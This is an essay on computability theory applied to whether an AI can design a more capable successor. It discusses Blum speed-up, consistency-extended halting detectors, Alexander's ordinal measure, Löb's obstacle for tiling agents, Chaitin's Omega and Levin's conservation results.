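To construct such a function f, we number all the programs and set a minimum time for each, with lower minimums for programs further down the list. For each input, we look for programs that finish in less than their minimum time and give f a different value from theirs, which rules them out as programs for f. The early programs take the longest to check because they have the highest minimums. But we need to rule out each program only once, so the first 100 can affect f only within some finite range of inputs. A program with a table of f's values in that range doesn't need to run those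 100 programs, so it can be much faster. A program with a table that covers the first 200 can be faster still.

But we can't tell how long the table has to be. Some of the first 100 programs will never answer too quickly, and no algorithm can always identify them, so we don't know when we have finished ruling programs out. The faster program exists, but the proof doesn't show how to write it. Van Emde Boas says that newcomers to the proof tend to miss this.

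Blum (1971), in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms*, proved that if the speed-up is large enough, no algorithm can turn every program for f into one that is faster by that amount. He had claimed this in 1967 based on a different result, that no algorithm can list programs for f so that every program for f has a much faster one on the list. (If one could, we could run the listed programs in parallel, and the combination would be too fast for any program on the list to be much faster.) He later admitted that the claim doesn't follow from that result, and gave a correct proof.

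These theorems are compatible with the results of Levin and Hutter, who found algorithms that are nearly as fast as any other. Levin's guarantee includes the time needed to check answers, and Blum's functions may have no quick check. Hutter's algorithm considers only programs that it can prove correct. Since f always has a program much faster than Hutter's algorithm, some of the faster programs must be correct even though this can't be proved in his formal system.

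### Is there always a better seed AI?

*AI is not enough* claims that there is always a better seed AI and that no algorithm can find it. Blum's theorems have the same form and, unlike that claim, have been proved, but they apply only to some functions. In the same 1967 paper, Blum described another function that takes an enormous number of steps to compute but has a program that is close to the fastest possible. Nobody has shown that designing an AI is more like the first kind of function than the second. Van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that the sets constructed for these proofs would represent an interesting mathematical theory.

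The rivals are also only faster, since every program for f gives the same answers. Speed matters in practice, but a rival might become faster only for inputs beyond 10^1000, and van Emde Boas agrees that such a program would be worthless for practical computing. A complete table would avoid the slow start, but we couldn't predict how long the program would have to be. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that for large enough speed-ups, no algorithm can put a limit on both the length of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it is slow.

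Here, "no algorithm can find it" means that no single algorithm can find a faster program for every program for f, which is what Blum proved. For each program taken separately, some algorithm does print a faster one, since the faster one is a finite string. In the construction above, we can narrow the search to a short list. Instead of storing a table, the faster program can store just the number of programs among the first 100 that will ever be ruled out, and use it to work out when to stop looking. This number is between 0 and 100, so there are 101 candidates, and a random guess has a 1 in 101 chance of being right, but we lack a way to be sure which candidate is correct.

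We may not need to guess if we can accept finitely many wrong answers. Blum also proved in 1971 that when every program for a function can be replaced by a sufficiently faster one that is right on all but finitely many inputs, an algorithm can find such replacements. The new program follows the old one while it searches for something more efficient, and it has given only finitely many wrong answers by the time it succeeds. An AI that designs its successors could accept those errors, since people and existing AI systems also make mistakes.

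The post's author would also have to show that people can do what Blum proved no algorithm can do. People would need to know which of the early programs will never be ruled out to find a correct and much faster program every time. There is no evidence that they can always know this, and if they can't, human help wouldn't remove the limit.

There may be tasks for which a better program always exists but no algorithm can reliably find it. Universal search would still eventually run any better seed AI that can exist as a program. The difficulty is recognising that it is better. An algorithm can compare two candidates on a million problems with checkable answers, but this doesn't prove the winner will do better on the next million. A person comparing them would have the same difficulty.

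## Can a designer build something more capable than itself?

Ewert's premise that an algorithm can construct only algorithms less sophisticated than itself also rests on the difficulty of recognising a better program. Ewert writes that people devising AI systems use their own halting detection to "verify and/or construct" the halting detection in those systems. But verifying a program and constructing it are different tasks. Any programmer can in a few minutes write a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture without knowing whether the search will ever stop. In the Avida experiment, random mutations produced programs that performed EQU, though nothing in Avida proved that they would work for every input.

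Ewert's premise is roughly true of proving a program correct. He needs it to be true of building one, and it isn't.

### What a builder can prove correct

Suppose a designer accepts only what it can prove in a formal theory T, and T proves that a certain halting detector, D, is never wrong. If D classifies a program as never halting, it does so in finitely many steps. Those steps can be checked in T, so T proves that D gives this answer. Since T also proves that D is never wrong, T proves that the program never halts. The same reasoning applies to every other case D can settle, so T can settle them all too.

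Ewert's remark that a builder has to know an addition is correct holds for a designer that insists on proof. Such a designer will never approve a detector that goes beyond what the designer could have proved without it. The detector may still be very useful, because it may answer in a second when the designer would need a thousand years to find the proof. But a designer does not have to insist on proof.

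### A detector that builds a better one

Let T be a sound theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. We can turn T into a partial halting detector that takes any program and goes through all the proofs in T, one after another. The detector answers "halts" if it finds a proof that the program halts, and "never halts" if it finds a proof that the program never halts. If T contains neither proof, the detector searches forever. Every answer it gives is correct because T proves only true statements.

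Consider a program, C, that goes through the same proofs and halts if it finds one that ends in a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. T is sound, so there is no such proof and C never halts. But the detector searches forever when given C, because T can't settle whether C halts. T doesn't prove that C halts, since that is false. A proof that C never halts would amount to a proof that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T can't prove that.

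We can add the statement "T is consistent" to T as an axiom and call the result T′. The new axiom is true, and valid reasoning from true axioms gives only true conclusions, so T′ is sound too. A detector that searches T′ gives every answer the old one gave, because T′ contains all the proofs in T. It also answers "never halts" for C. If we compare detectors by which programs they can decide, as Ewert does, the new one is more powerful. More generally, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that a sound extension of a sound theory of arithmetic is stronger than the original if it proves the original's consistency.

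The change takes no insight. "T is consistent" is a long formula about numbers, but a short program can write it out from the rules that identify T's axioms and add it as an axiom. If we include this program in the old detector, so that it prints the new detector on request, the old detector is an algorithm that constructs a more sophisticated one. The new detector can include the program too and construct another, with the extra axiom "T′ is consistent".

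T can't prove that T′ is sound or even consistent, because proving T′ consistent would also prove the consistency of T, which is part of T′. So the old detector fails Ewert's test because it can't prove that its addition is correct, even though it is.

T can prove something weaker, that if T makes no mistakes about which programs halt, then T′ makes none either. There are two kinds of mistake to consider:

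- Suppose T′ proves that some program p halts when it doesn't. T′ assumes only one thing that T doesn't, that C never halts, so T must prove that either p or C halts. It therefore proves that a program which runs p and C side by side, and stops when either stops, will halt. But neither of them ever stops, so T has made a mistake.
- Suppose T′ proves that p never halts when it does. T can prove that p halts by following it until it stops, so T′ contradicts itself. This means that T proves that C halts, which is again a mistake.

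The old detector can therefore show that its successor is as trustworthy as its own theory, but not that either is trustworthy. People who extend their own methods often face the same limit.

The starting theory has to be sound, not just consistent. If we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" to ordinary arithmetic, the result is still consistent, because by Gödel's second theorem arithmetic can't refute that axiom. But if the editing program then adds "this theory is consistent", it creates a contradiction, because a consistent theory can't contain an inconsistent arithmetic. The program would therefore make a slightly wrong detector useless.

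Tests don't always show whether a detector is right. If it wrongly reports that a program halts, we can't be sure of the mistake however long we run the program. We can avoid this by requiring the detector to output the number of steps the program will take, then checking whether the program halts by that step.

Ewert conceded on ID the Future that one can always add another pattern to a halting detector, which already allows for this. Here the pattern is that programs searching T for a contradiction never halt. Somebody may have to supply a sound theory at the start, but after that a program can add the patterns, and they are correct whether or not the program can prove it.

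Ewert could object that the old detector had its successor's power all along, since it could have printed the successor and run it. But if a machine's intelligence includes that of everything it could build, then by definition no machine can build a more intelligent one. That definition wouldn't prevent the singularity, the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Ewert wants to rule out. A modest seed AI would count as superintelligent from the start, and its descendants would still transform the world.

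### Alexander's theorem

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), the mathematician Samuel Alexander proves that a machine which knows certain things about its child must be more intelligent than the child. This seems to support Ewert. Alexander measures intelligence with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω·2, ω² and far larger ones. There is no largest ordinal, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

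Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, explains how programs can serve as notations for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever, stands for ω. In general, a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all the ordinals its outputs stand for. A program that prints itself is not a notation, because the ordinal it stood for would have to be larger than itself.

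An agent's intelligence, on this measure, is the smallest ordinal above all those for which it knows a notation. Alexander justifies the measure by arguing that reaching much larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and generalisation. For example, instead of writing a separate program for each of ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, we can see the pattern and write one program that prints them all. The scale has no top that a machine could reach, because a program that printed all the notations and nothing else would itself be a notation, and its ordinal would have to be larger than itself.

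Suppose that a machine X creates a machine Y. Both are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true, and X knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful. If someone orders Y to list notations forever, X can use Y's code to write a program P that prints the same list. Since X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything on the list is a notation, and so that P is a notation too. P stands for the smallest ordinal above everything on the list, and that ordinal is Y's intelligence. X knows a notation for it, so X ranks higher than Y.

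If Y creates another machine in the same way, that machine ranks lower still. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, so the line of machines can't continue forever. Alexander argued in 2019 that this seems to disprove, or at least severely limit, the possibility of an intelligence explosion. He thinks even readers who reject his measure should take the result seriously, because he can state the conclusion that the line must end without mentioning intelligence.

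We can't tell from this conclusion how soon the line ends, though. A machine that ranks at ω could have a child that ranks at a trillion, followed by a trillion generations, each one step lower. Alexander also points out that a child may be much faster than its parent and better at solving practical problems. His machines are idealised, since they know every logical consequence of what they know, however long it would take to work out.

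### Knowing the code and knowing that it is truthful

Alexander thinks a machine that designs another will normally know its code. He quotes Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", since they have only the properties he gave them. The remark is wrong for programs, because programmers don't always know whether their programs halt. But the theorem only requires the designer to know the text of the code, and a designer can usually keep a copy.

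The theorem still applies if X creates its child, Y, partly at random. If X knows that Y is one of ten possible machines, and that Y is truthful whichever it is, then X knows that all ten are truthful, so each of them, including Y, ranks below X.

A child that learns from the world is a better candidate for overtaking its parent. Alexander replies that the child will have made only finitely many observations at any given time, and that a parent told what they were would rank above the child. But the parent that built the child didn't have this information, so the child may have overtaken that parent. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent learns from a trusted mathematics professor that a certain very large ordinal exists. A child could go further than its parent by learning from such a professor if the parent had no similar help.

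The other assumption, that X knows Y is truthful, is much stronger, because X has to know that none of the infinitely many statements Y might make is false. Designers of complicated software don't know this about their products, because they have only test results and perhaps proofs about some parts.

The assumption even excludes exact copies. A truthful machine that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, and the copy can do the same, so an endless line of machines can exist in which none ranks below its parent. Alexander accepts this, and it doesn't contradict his theorem. William Reinhardt showed in 1985 that such a machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness, so a machine that knows its code can't know that its copy is truthful.

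We can also construct a line in which each machine is more intelligent than its parent. A truthful machine that knows its own code can write a program P that lists every notation the machine itself would ever list. P is a notation, since the machine is truthful, but the machine can't know that. It can still build a child that has all its own knowledge plus the statement "P is a notation". This child is truthful and, by Alexander's measure, more intelligent than its parent. The construction is another form of the earlier step from T to T′, because the parent again builds something better by adding a true statement it can't prove.

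### A second designer

Alexander proposes that the line can continue if two machines design a child together, each writing part of the code and keeping it secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the child, but neither knows its whole code, so the theorem doesn't force the child to rank below either of them. He compares this to the principle, named after Charles Darwin and Andrew Knight, that no line of organisms can go on forever with only one parent in every generation. For example, plants that normally fertilise themselves occasionally cross with others.

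If a single machine made both designers, it may be able to work out the child's code and know that the child is truthful. The child would then rank below this grandparent. Alexander suggests that people who want powerful AI might therefore build a wide variety of machines, and that people who want to contain it might build only one.

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, an AI can't create a more intelligent one without "outside help". This sounds like the view in *AI is not enough*, but the outside help is another machine, which can be entirely algorithmic. Hiding half the code from each designer is also an odd kind of help, because it doesn't make the child any more capable. It only removes the knowledge that the theorem relies on to rank a parent higher.

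### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Some designers might have good reason to insist on proof, especially if a mistake in the successor could be disastrous. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a machine that acts only when it can prove, in a theory T, that the action serves its goal. The machine is meant to build a successor that follows the same rule. An agent tiles itself, according to LessWrong's *tiling agents* page, if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

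The parent can't foresee every situation the successor will face, so it has to prove in general that whatever the successor does will serve the goal. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action serves the goal. The parent therefore needs T to prove, for every possible action, "if T proves that this action serves the goal, then it does".

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" for a statement A only if it can already prove A. Pakhomov and colleagues note that we can regard this as another form of Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T does prove "if T proves A, then A is true", and add the axiom "A is false". The enlarged theory then proves that T doesn't prove A. If T doesn't prove A, adding "A is false" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent theory can do that, so adding "A is false"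 does cause a contradiction, and T therefore proves A.

The parent can therefore approve only actions it can already prove are good, one by one, which largely defeats the purpose of having a successor. It could instead choose a successor with a weaker theory that T proves sound. If every generation does this, the theories keep getting weaker, much as Alexander's machines do. Alexander mentions that logicians have constructed endless descending series of theories, but he says these constructions work only in languages less expressive than the one his machines use.

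This doesn't rule out intelligent machines building more intelligent ones. The obstacle arises because the parent won't act without a proof, not because the successor is more capable, since it arises even when the successor is an exact copy. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may have to pass up a change like the one from T to T′ because it also requires a proof.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. The paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

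People also trust minds that they can't prove consistent. Rucker (2020) considers someone who has got to know a humanlike machine and sees that its algorithm leads to truths. He says any reasonable person would then feel like asserting that the machine will never contradict itself, which the machine itself can't prove. This confidence is reasonable but isn't a proof, and another machine could acquire it from the same evidence.

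### Repeating the step past infinity

Suppose a machine repeatedly extends a theory by adding the axiom that the theory is consistent. It starts with ordinary arithmetic, T(0). T(1) is T(0) plus the axiom that T(0) is consistent, T(2) is T(1) plus the axiom that T(1) is consistent, and so on. Combining all the finite stages gives a single theory, T(ω). Adding the axiom that T(ω) is consistent gives T(ω + 1), and the sequence continues with no last stage.

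In his doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), Turing investigated whether a series of this kind could solve every problem if it went far enough. The step from one theory to the next is the mechanical one we have already seen. Combining infinitely many theories is also mechanical if we have a program that lists the stages to combine. That program is a notation, essentially in Alexander's sense. The difficulty is that many different programs stand for ω, and the theory we end up with can depend on which one we use.

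Turing proved that for every program p that never halts, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves that p never halts. This seems to solve the halting problem in barely more than infinitely many steps. A simplified version of his construction shows what is wrong:

1. Write a program N that prints the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, and runs p for one more step each time. If p ever halts, N prints itself.
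2. If p never halts, N is a perfectly good notation for ω.
3. If p halts, N is not a notation. Its theory then contains the axiom that this same theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.
4. The next theory has the axiom that N's theory is consistent. It can go through step 3 and conclude that p never halts.

The proof is correct, but we have no reason to trust the theory unless we know that N is a notation, and N is a notation only if p never halts, which is what we set out to prove. Turing said his completeness theorem was "of no value" for this reason. The completeness theorem shows that we can prove Fermat's last theorem this way if it is true, but accepting the notation amounts to assuming Fermat's theorem. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, calls the paper's results equivocal and perhaps somewhat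 disappointing to Turing.

Turing went beyond consistency and added, at each stage, every statement of the form "if the theory proves A, then A is true". He conjectured that this would eventually yield every truth of arithmetic. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, the logician Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962 but showed that it holds for a stronger addition. For every property, Feferman instead added the statement that if the theory proves case by case that each number has the property, then all numbers have it. Repeating this addition makes every true statement of arithmetic provable, and Feferman's construction never needs to go beyond the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

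Pakhomov and colleagues found much lower limits on the number of stages, using a broader class of orderings than Turing and Feferman did. For a true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z…", an ordering of the same type as ω + 1 is enough. They regard having an upper limit as a negative result, because it means the number of stages doesn't measure how hard a statement is to prove, since the difficulty can lie in the choice of ordering instead.

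No algorithm can list all the correct notations and nothing else. If one could, we could run through the corresponding theories, collect their proofs, and settle every halting question. Recognising all the correct notations is much harder than the halting problem, so even an oracle that settled every halting question couldn't do it.

### What this gives the defender of continued input

Turing's own interpretation comes fairly close to the view that every advance needs something non-algorithmic. He divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, which makes spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, and ingenuity, which arranges propositions and diagrams so that the intuitive steps are easy to accept. Given enough time, a machine can do without ingenuity by searching through all the proofs. But Gödel's theorem shows that no finite set of rules can replace all intuition. In Turing's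 series of theories, the intuitive step is to recognise that a formula stands for an ordinal, and everything else is mechanical.

A defender of continued non-algorithmic input can therefore point to an endless task that no single algorithm can complete. This is a much better example than the axioms of arithmetic. But the task requires getting every case right. Turing said that intuitive judgements are often but by no means always correct, and an algorithm can make judgements like that. It can also recognise infinitely many correct notations without error if it gives no answer in other cases.

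Feferman found that there are endless paths through the notations along which the theories prove every truth of arithmetic. Someone who could follow such a path would need no further help. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that none of these paths can be defined, even by a statement of the form "there is a set such that…" followed by a condition expressible in the language of arithmetic. The paper concludes, as Feferman did, that these results have limited significance for what we can come to know. A non-algorithmic helper would need an extraordinary power to guide us along such a path, and nobody has given any evidence that human intuition has that power.

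Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that people must also get stuck at some point, because no algorithm can name all the ordinals. Lucas, in an interview with Simply Charly, suspected that Hofstadter had not fully understood the theorem behind this argument. Lucas has a point, because a limit on algorithms applies to people only if people are algorithmic, which is the question. But the theorem gives no reason to think that people don't get stuck.

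### Good against Lucas

The statistician I. J. Good had already used these series of theories against Lucas's Gödelian argument. In *Human and Machine Logic*, Good (1967, republished 2003) calls a person's victory in printing a computer's Gödel sentence "hollow", because a second computer could replace the person by running the program that constructs such sentences. A single computer that automatically adds every new Gödel sentence corresponds to T(ω), and it could go further if it could represent larger ordinals. Good illustrated this with a series of gods in which each Zeus made the one before him, another Zeus made all of those, and so on past infinity.

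Good believed that a sufficiently well-written program could go as far in counting ordinals as any human. He had no proof, but he had a good challenge for anyone who says that people can always improve a given program. They haven't made a case until they describe how to make the improvement, and once they do, somebody can program it. Good was a little careless in saying that adding a Gödel sentence to a consistent system always gives another consistent system. The theory with the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" is a counterexample.

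Lucas (2003) replied, much as he had to Turing, that what some *other* machine could do is irrelevant. He agreed that a contest of one-upmanship would end in a draw, since the person can always find a new sentence and the mechanist can always find a new machine. But he was asking whether one specified machine is equal to one particular person.

This reply might help Lucas if he could show that the person knows the sentence is true. It doesn't help anyone who thinks that designers need continued non-algorithmic input. A chain of designers consists of different machines, so it matters that another machine succeeds where this one fails. By conceding that the second computer does as well as the person on the original test, Lucas concedes that a machine's successor can do what the machine could not.

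A single mechanical rule still has limits. If one program generates a series of theories without outside information, we can combine them into one theory, and that theory will leave some halting questions open. Each machine in the series can be more powerful than the last, but none can settle those questions. To go further, a machine needs a different rule. It might find one by searching or get one from another machine, and an algorithm could propose a correct rule without being able to prove it correct.

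The philosopher David Lewis made a similar distinction in discussing what he called Lucas arithmetic, a body of true statements that no Turing machine can produce in full. According to Lewis's argument, as reported in *Lucas against Mechanism* (Lucas, 2003), Lucas would certainly not be a Turing machine if he could produce all of it. But he could go well beyond ordinary arithmetic and still be a machine, because machines can also produce larger and larger parts of Lucas arithmetic.

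## How much a single non-algorithmic step could supply

The Finger of God reply needs only one non-algorithmic event, but it doesn't specify what the recipient gets from it. If the recipient gets a finite message, such as a blueprint, some algorithm could have printed it too. The event could still help by supplying the right message. A short program can print every 1,000-bit message, but that doesn't help someone who needs one of them and can't tell which.

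A non-algorithmic step could supply the right message without a search. The halting problem illustrates how much this might help, since no algorithm can always recognise the right message about it.

### Eleven bits that answer 2,046 questions

Suppose we want to know which programs of up to 10 bits halt. There are 2,046 possible programs (2 of one bit, 4 of two bits, and so on up to 1,024 of ten bits), so a table with a yes or no for each would take 2,046 bits. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) explains that we only need to know how many of them halt. This number is between 0 and 2,046, so it fits in 11 bits. If it is 1,200, we can run all the programs in parallel until 1,200 have halted, and then we know that the other 846 will run forever.

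Without the message, we could still run the programs and count the ones that stop. Our count would eventually reach 1,200 and stay there, but we wouldn't know that it was final, because another program might be about to stop. Guessing the total doesn't solve this. If our guess is too low, we find out when one more program stops. If it is too high, we wait forever for another program to stop and can never be sure that the guess was wrong.

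The message could even be one of the 2,046 programs. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin credits Janis Barzdin with noticing in 1968 that it is enough to know which of the halting programs runs longest. We run that program alongside the others, and any still running when it stops will never stop. That program may look like the rest, so a recipient who forgot which one it was couldn't work it out.

### Omega

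A count for programs of up to 10 bits can't be used for longer ones. Chaitin's *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010) describes a single number, Omega, whose first n binary digits are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt, for any n. The programs have to be in a code where no program is the beginning of another, as in universal search. If we choose the bits of a program by tossing a coin, Omega is the probability that the program halts. A halting program of L bits contributes 1/2^L to this probability, because that is the chance of tossing exactly its bits.

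Suppose Omega begins 0.101 in binary, so it is between 5/8 and 6/8. We run all programs in parallel, and whenever one halts we add its contribution to a running total. The total eventually passes 5/8. If a program of 3 bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 1/8 and take the total past 6/8, which is impossible. So every program of up to 3 bits that is still running will run forever.

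No program much shorter than n bits can generate the first n digits of Omega. Given those digits, a program can find the first string that no program of n bits or fewer can print. If a much shorter program could generate the digits, adding a few instructions to it would give a program of fewer than n bits that prints this string, which is a contradiction. The same limit applies to proofs. According to Chaitin, a formal theory that determines n digits of Omega must take about n bits to specify.

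With the message, we know when we can stop waiting, but the wait is no shorter. If we had a formula that took n and gave a number of steps within which every halting program of up to n bits would have halted, we could solve the halting problem by running each program for that long. Since this is impossible, there is no such formula, and the wait grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, which makes the short message hopelessly slow to use. A complete table of answers would avoid the wait but would soon be too big to store, since programs of up to 100 bits would need about 2.5 × 10^30 entries.

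### The reach of one gift

The usual proof that the halting problem is unsolvable uses a program that does the opposite of the halting program's output. Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* gives another proof, which also shows how much a non-algorithmic step of a given size could supply. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits could decide halting for all programs of up to a million bits. We could build it into a larger program, P, by adding perhaps another 1,000 bits of instructions. P finds all the programs of up to a million bits that halt, runs them, and collects their outputs. It then prints the smallest positive whole number that isn't among those outputs, and halts. But P has only about 2,000 bits, so it is one of the programs it ran, and the number it prints must be among the outputs, which is a contradiction.

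More generally, no program much shorter than N bits can decide halting for all programs of up to N bits. This holds whether an algorithm or a non-algorithmic step produced the program.

The limit also applies to everything the program designs. Suppose the first designer is a program of N bits, including its gift, and each designer writes the next without outside information. To specify the billionth designer, we need only the first one, some fixed instructions, and the number one billion, which fits in 30 bits. So the billionth designer, however long its code, is equivalent to a program of little more than N bits, and it can't decide halting for all programs much longer than that.

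The detectors that improve by adding consistency axioms have the same limit. There is a length beyond which none of them settles *every* program.

A single non-algorithmic step isn't enough to decide whether programs of ever greater length halt. Each extra bit of program length requires about one more bit of information that algorithms can't supply, so the defender of continued non-algorithmic input is right on this point. But there is no sign that people can keep supplying this information. Ewert notes that people have solved the busy beaver problem only for very short programs.

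### Why a random step doesn't help

Levin proved that a chain of designers is extremely unlikely to pick up the extra bits by luck. He measures the information two strings share by how many bits we save when we describe them together rather than separately. For example, if the shortest programs for two strings are 500 and 400 bits long, and the shortest program that prints both is 850 bits long, the strings share 50 bits.

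Computation can't increase the information one string has about another by more than a constant. *Randomness Conservation over Algorithms* (2013) states a version of this for the endless sequence that records which programs halt. The constant depends on the algorithm, because its code might already contain some of the answers. Chance is unlikely to supply much either. The probability that a random string contains k bits of information about Omega is at most roughly 1/2^k, which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in 10^30 for 100 bits. These results are about one particular target, whereas the "conservation of information" that Dembski and Marks apply to searches averages over all possible targets.

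An endless series of coin tosses is almost certainly non-algorithmic, and Levin gives an example of a task that dice can do but algorithms can't, which is to produce longer and longer strings that no program of half their length can print. An algorithm fails because we can specify its millionth output with just the algorithm and the number one million. Dice hardly ever fail, because fewer than one in 10^150 of all 1,000-bit strings can be printed by a program of 500 bits or fewer.

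Random choices work well here because almost any answer will do, but they are only guesses when just one answer is right. Researchers proved in 1956 that if an algorithm that can toss coins has a nonzero probability of producing a particular infinite sequence, an algorithm without coins can produce it too.

*AI is not enough* considers an undetermined event as a starting point. Such an event could stop the regress without giving the first designer any information about halting. Random events can help a search, as mutations did in Avida, but an algorithm can supply them.

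Gödel thought that as mathematicians reflect on what their basic concepts mean, more and more axioms become evident to them, in a way that no machine can imitate. He hoped they could eventually answer every clear yes-or-no question this way. Levin takes the idea seriously because the failure of algorithms doesn't by itself rule out other methods. He describes an artificial theory that no algorithm can complete, but that we can complete with 99% probability by tossing a coin to choose one axiom from each pair in a list. This doesn't work for ordinary arithmetic, because any completion of arithmetic contains a great deal of information about numbers like Omega.

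To rule out all other methods, Levin proposes the Independence Postulate. According to the postulate, a sequence we can define with a short mathematical statement has very little information in common with one we can locate in the physical world with short directions. For instance, all the mathematics ever published would contain little information about the complete list of arithmetical truths. He reasons that we seem able to explain complicated processes by simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random, and neither kind adds this sort of information. If some process kept supplying such information, we would eventually trace it to an elementary source that we couldn't explain further.

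Levin admits that nobody can rule out such a source. He compares his postulate to the principle that we can't get power from uniform heat, which we also accept but can't prove. A Finger of God that wrote down the digits of Omega would be a coherent exception to the postulate, but nobody has found one.

### Evolution with an oracle

Chaitin designed a mathematical model of evolution that shows what a continued supply of this information could do. Each organism is a program that prints a whole number, and the larger the number, the fitter the organism. We can measure progress by the busy beaver number BB(N), the largest number that a program of up to N bits can print. A mutation is also a program, one that turns the current organism into a new one. The new organism replaces the old one if it prints a larger number. A mutation of n bits has probability 1/2^n, so shorter mutations are more likely.

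The number of mutations needed to reach BB(N) depends on how they are chosen. The last column is approximate because it omits constants and logarithms.

| Choice of mutations | Growth rate | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, starting from scratch each time | 2^N | 10^30 |
| Random, building on the current organism | about N² | 10,000 |
| Picked by hand in a good order | N | 100 |

The faster methods approach Omega from below. The organism stores a number less than Omega, and the mutations try to raise it by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the new number is below Omega, the new organism halts and prints a larger number than before. If it is above Omega, the organism waits forever for programs that never halt. To simplify, suppose that Omega is 0.7 and we start from 0. Adding 1/2 works. Adding 1/4 would then give 0.75, so it fails. Adding 1/8 gives 0.625, which works, and so does adding 1/16, which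 gives 0.6875. After four attempts, we are within 1/16 of Omega. Random mutations take longer because many come in the wrong order, but these do no harm.

In Chaitin's model, something has to remove the organisms that never halt. No algorithm can always identify them, so Chaitin adds an oracle, which also removes mutations that never finish. He says that only this oracle lets the model do what no mechanical process could, and that each of the oracle's answers contributes just one bit. If we disconnected the oracle after 100 answers, the organisms would contain at most about 100 digits of Omega, and this kind of progress would soon end.

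The model therefore illustrates continued non-algorithmic input well, but it isn't evidence that real evolution has any. Chaitin calls it only a sketch of a possible direction for a theory, and he questions its reliance on the oracle for mutations. Real organisms have a time limit instead of an oracle. An embryo that would take a thousand years to develop dies, and nothing has to determine whether it would have finished.

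A computer can also apply a deadline by running a program only for the allowed time. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), Abrahão proved that when the programs and mutations have limited running time, complexity still grows at roughly the rate in the second row of the table. But this complexity is measured relative to the time limit, so an observer with much more time might not find the results complex.

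*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) presents the oracle version as an example of open-ended evolution. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) adds that, under the same formal definition, no decidable system with computable dynamics can evolve in an open-ended way. Someone who thinks intelligence needs continued non-algorithmic input could cite this result, but the 2016 paper's example measures progress by busy beaver numbers, which no algorithm can list. The result leaves open whether a computable system could keep improving in more ordinary ways, such as by writing faster programs.

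### Is there something like Omega in our genes?

In 2000 Hutter suggested that evolution, with its enormous computational power, might have developed "something like Omega" and coded it into our genes, where it now guides human reasoning. He wasn't persuaded by Penrose's argument and saw no need to put non-computable devices into an AI system, but he thought this possibility was a more serious problem. If it were true, a simple algorithm might take far too long to become intelligent by itself. We could copy the information from our genes or brains into an AI system, but then we would not have a simple formal definition of intelligence, because the most important part would be a long string of data.

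Taken literally, the suggestion is very hard to believe. If evolution consists of computation and chance, Levin's results give it roughly one chance in 10^30 of gaining 100 bits of information about Omega. A brain also couldn't use many of Omega's digits, because getting the answers out of them would take absurdly long. Chaitin puts the human genome at 6 billion bits, so even if it contained only digits of Omega, they could settle halting only for programs of up to about 6 billion bits.

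The suggestion is more plausible if "something like Omega" means the results of a very long computation. Over billions of years, selection has tested a vast number of organisms, and our genes preserve some of what worked. An algorithm could in principle repeat the process, but a new AI system doesn't have billions of years. Information like this could be enormously valuable even if an algorithm could produce it. We could also copy it into a machine, and would only need to do so once.

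### Information for observers in a hurry

Levin's results seem to leave a puzzle about how a program can learn anything by thinking if computation can't create information. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, started with the rules of chess and a learning algorithm, both easy to describe. It became far better than people by playing against itself, without studying any human games. By Levin's measure, the trained system contains hardly any information beyond the rules, the algorithm and any random numbers it used, because someone with unlimited time could recreate it from them. But recreating it would take longer than the minute a player might have to choose a move.

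*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure that takes this into account. Suppose we describe some data in two parts. The first is a program that predicts the data within a given time limit, and the second corrects the program's mistakes. We choose the program that makes the whole description shortest on average. That program's length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with that much time can learn. The average length of the corrections is the amount that still looks random to this observer.

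Epiplexity is high when a long program predicts a string much better than a short one does. A string of coin tosses has low epiplexity because no program predicts it better than a very short one that gives every outcome the same chance. The string 010101… also has low epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it perfectly.

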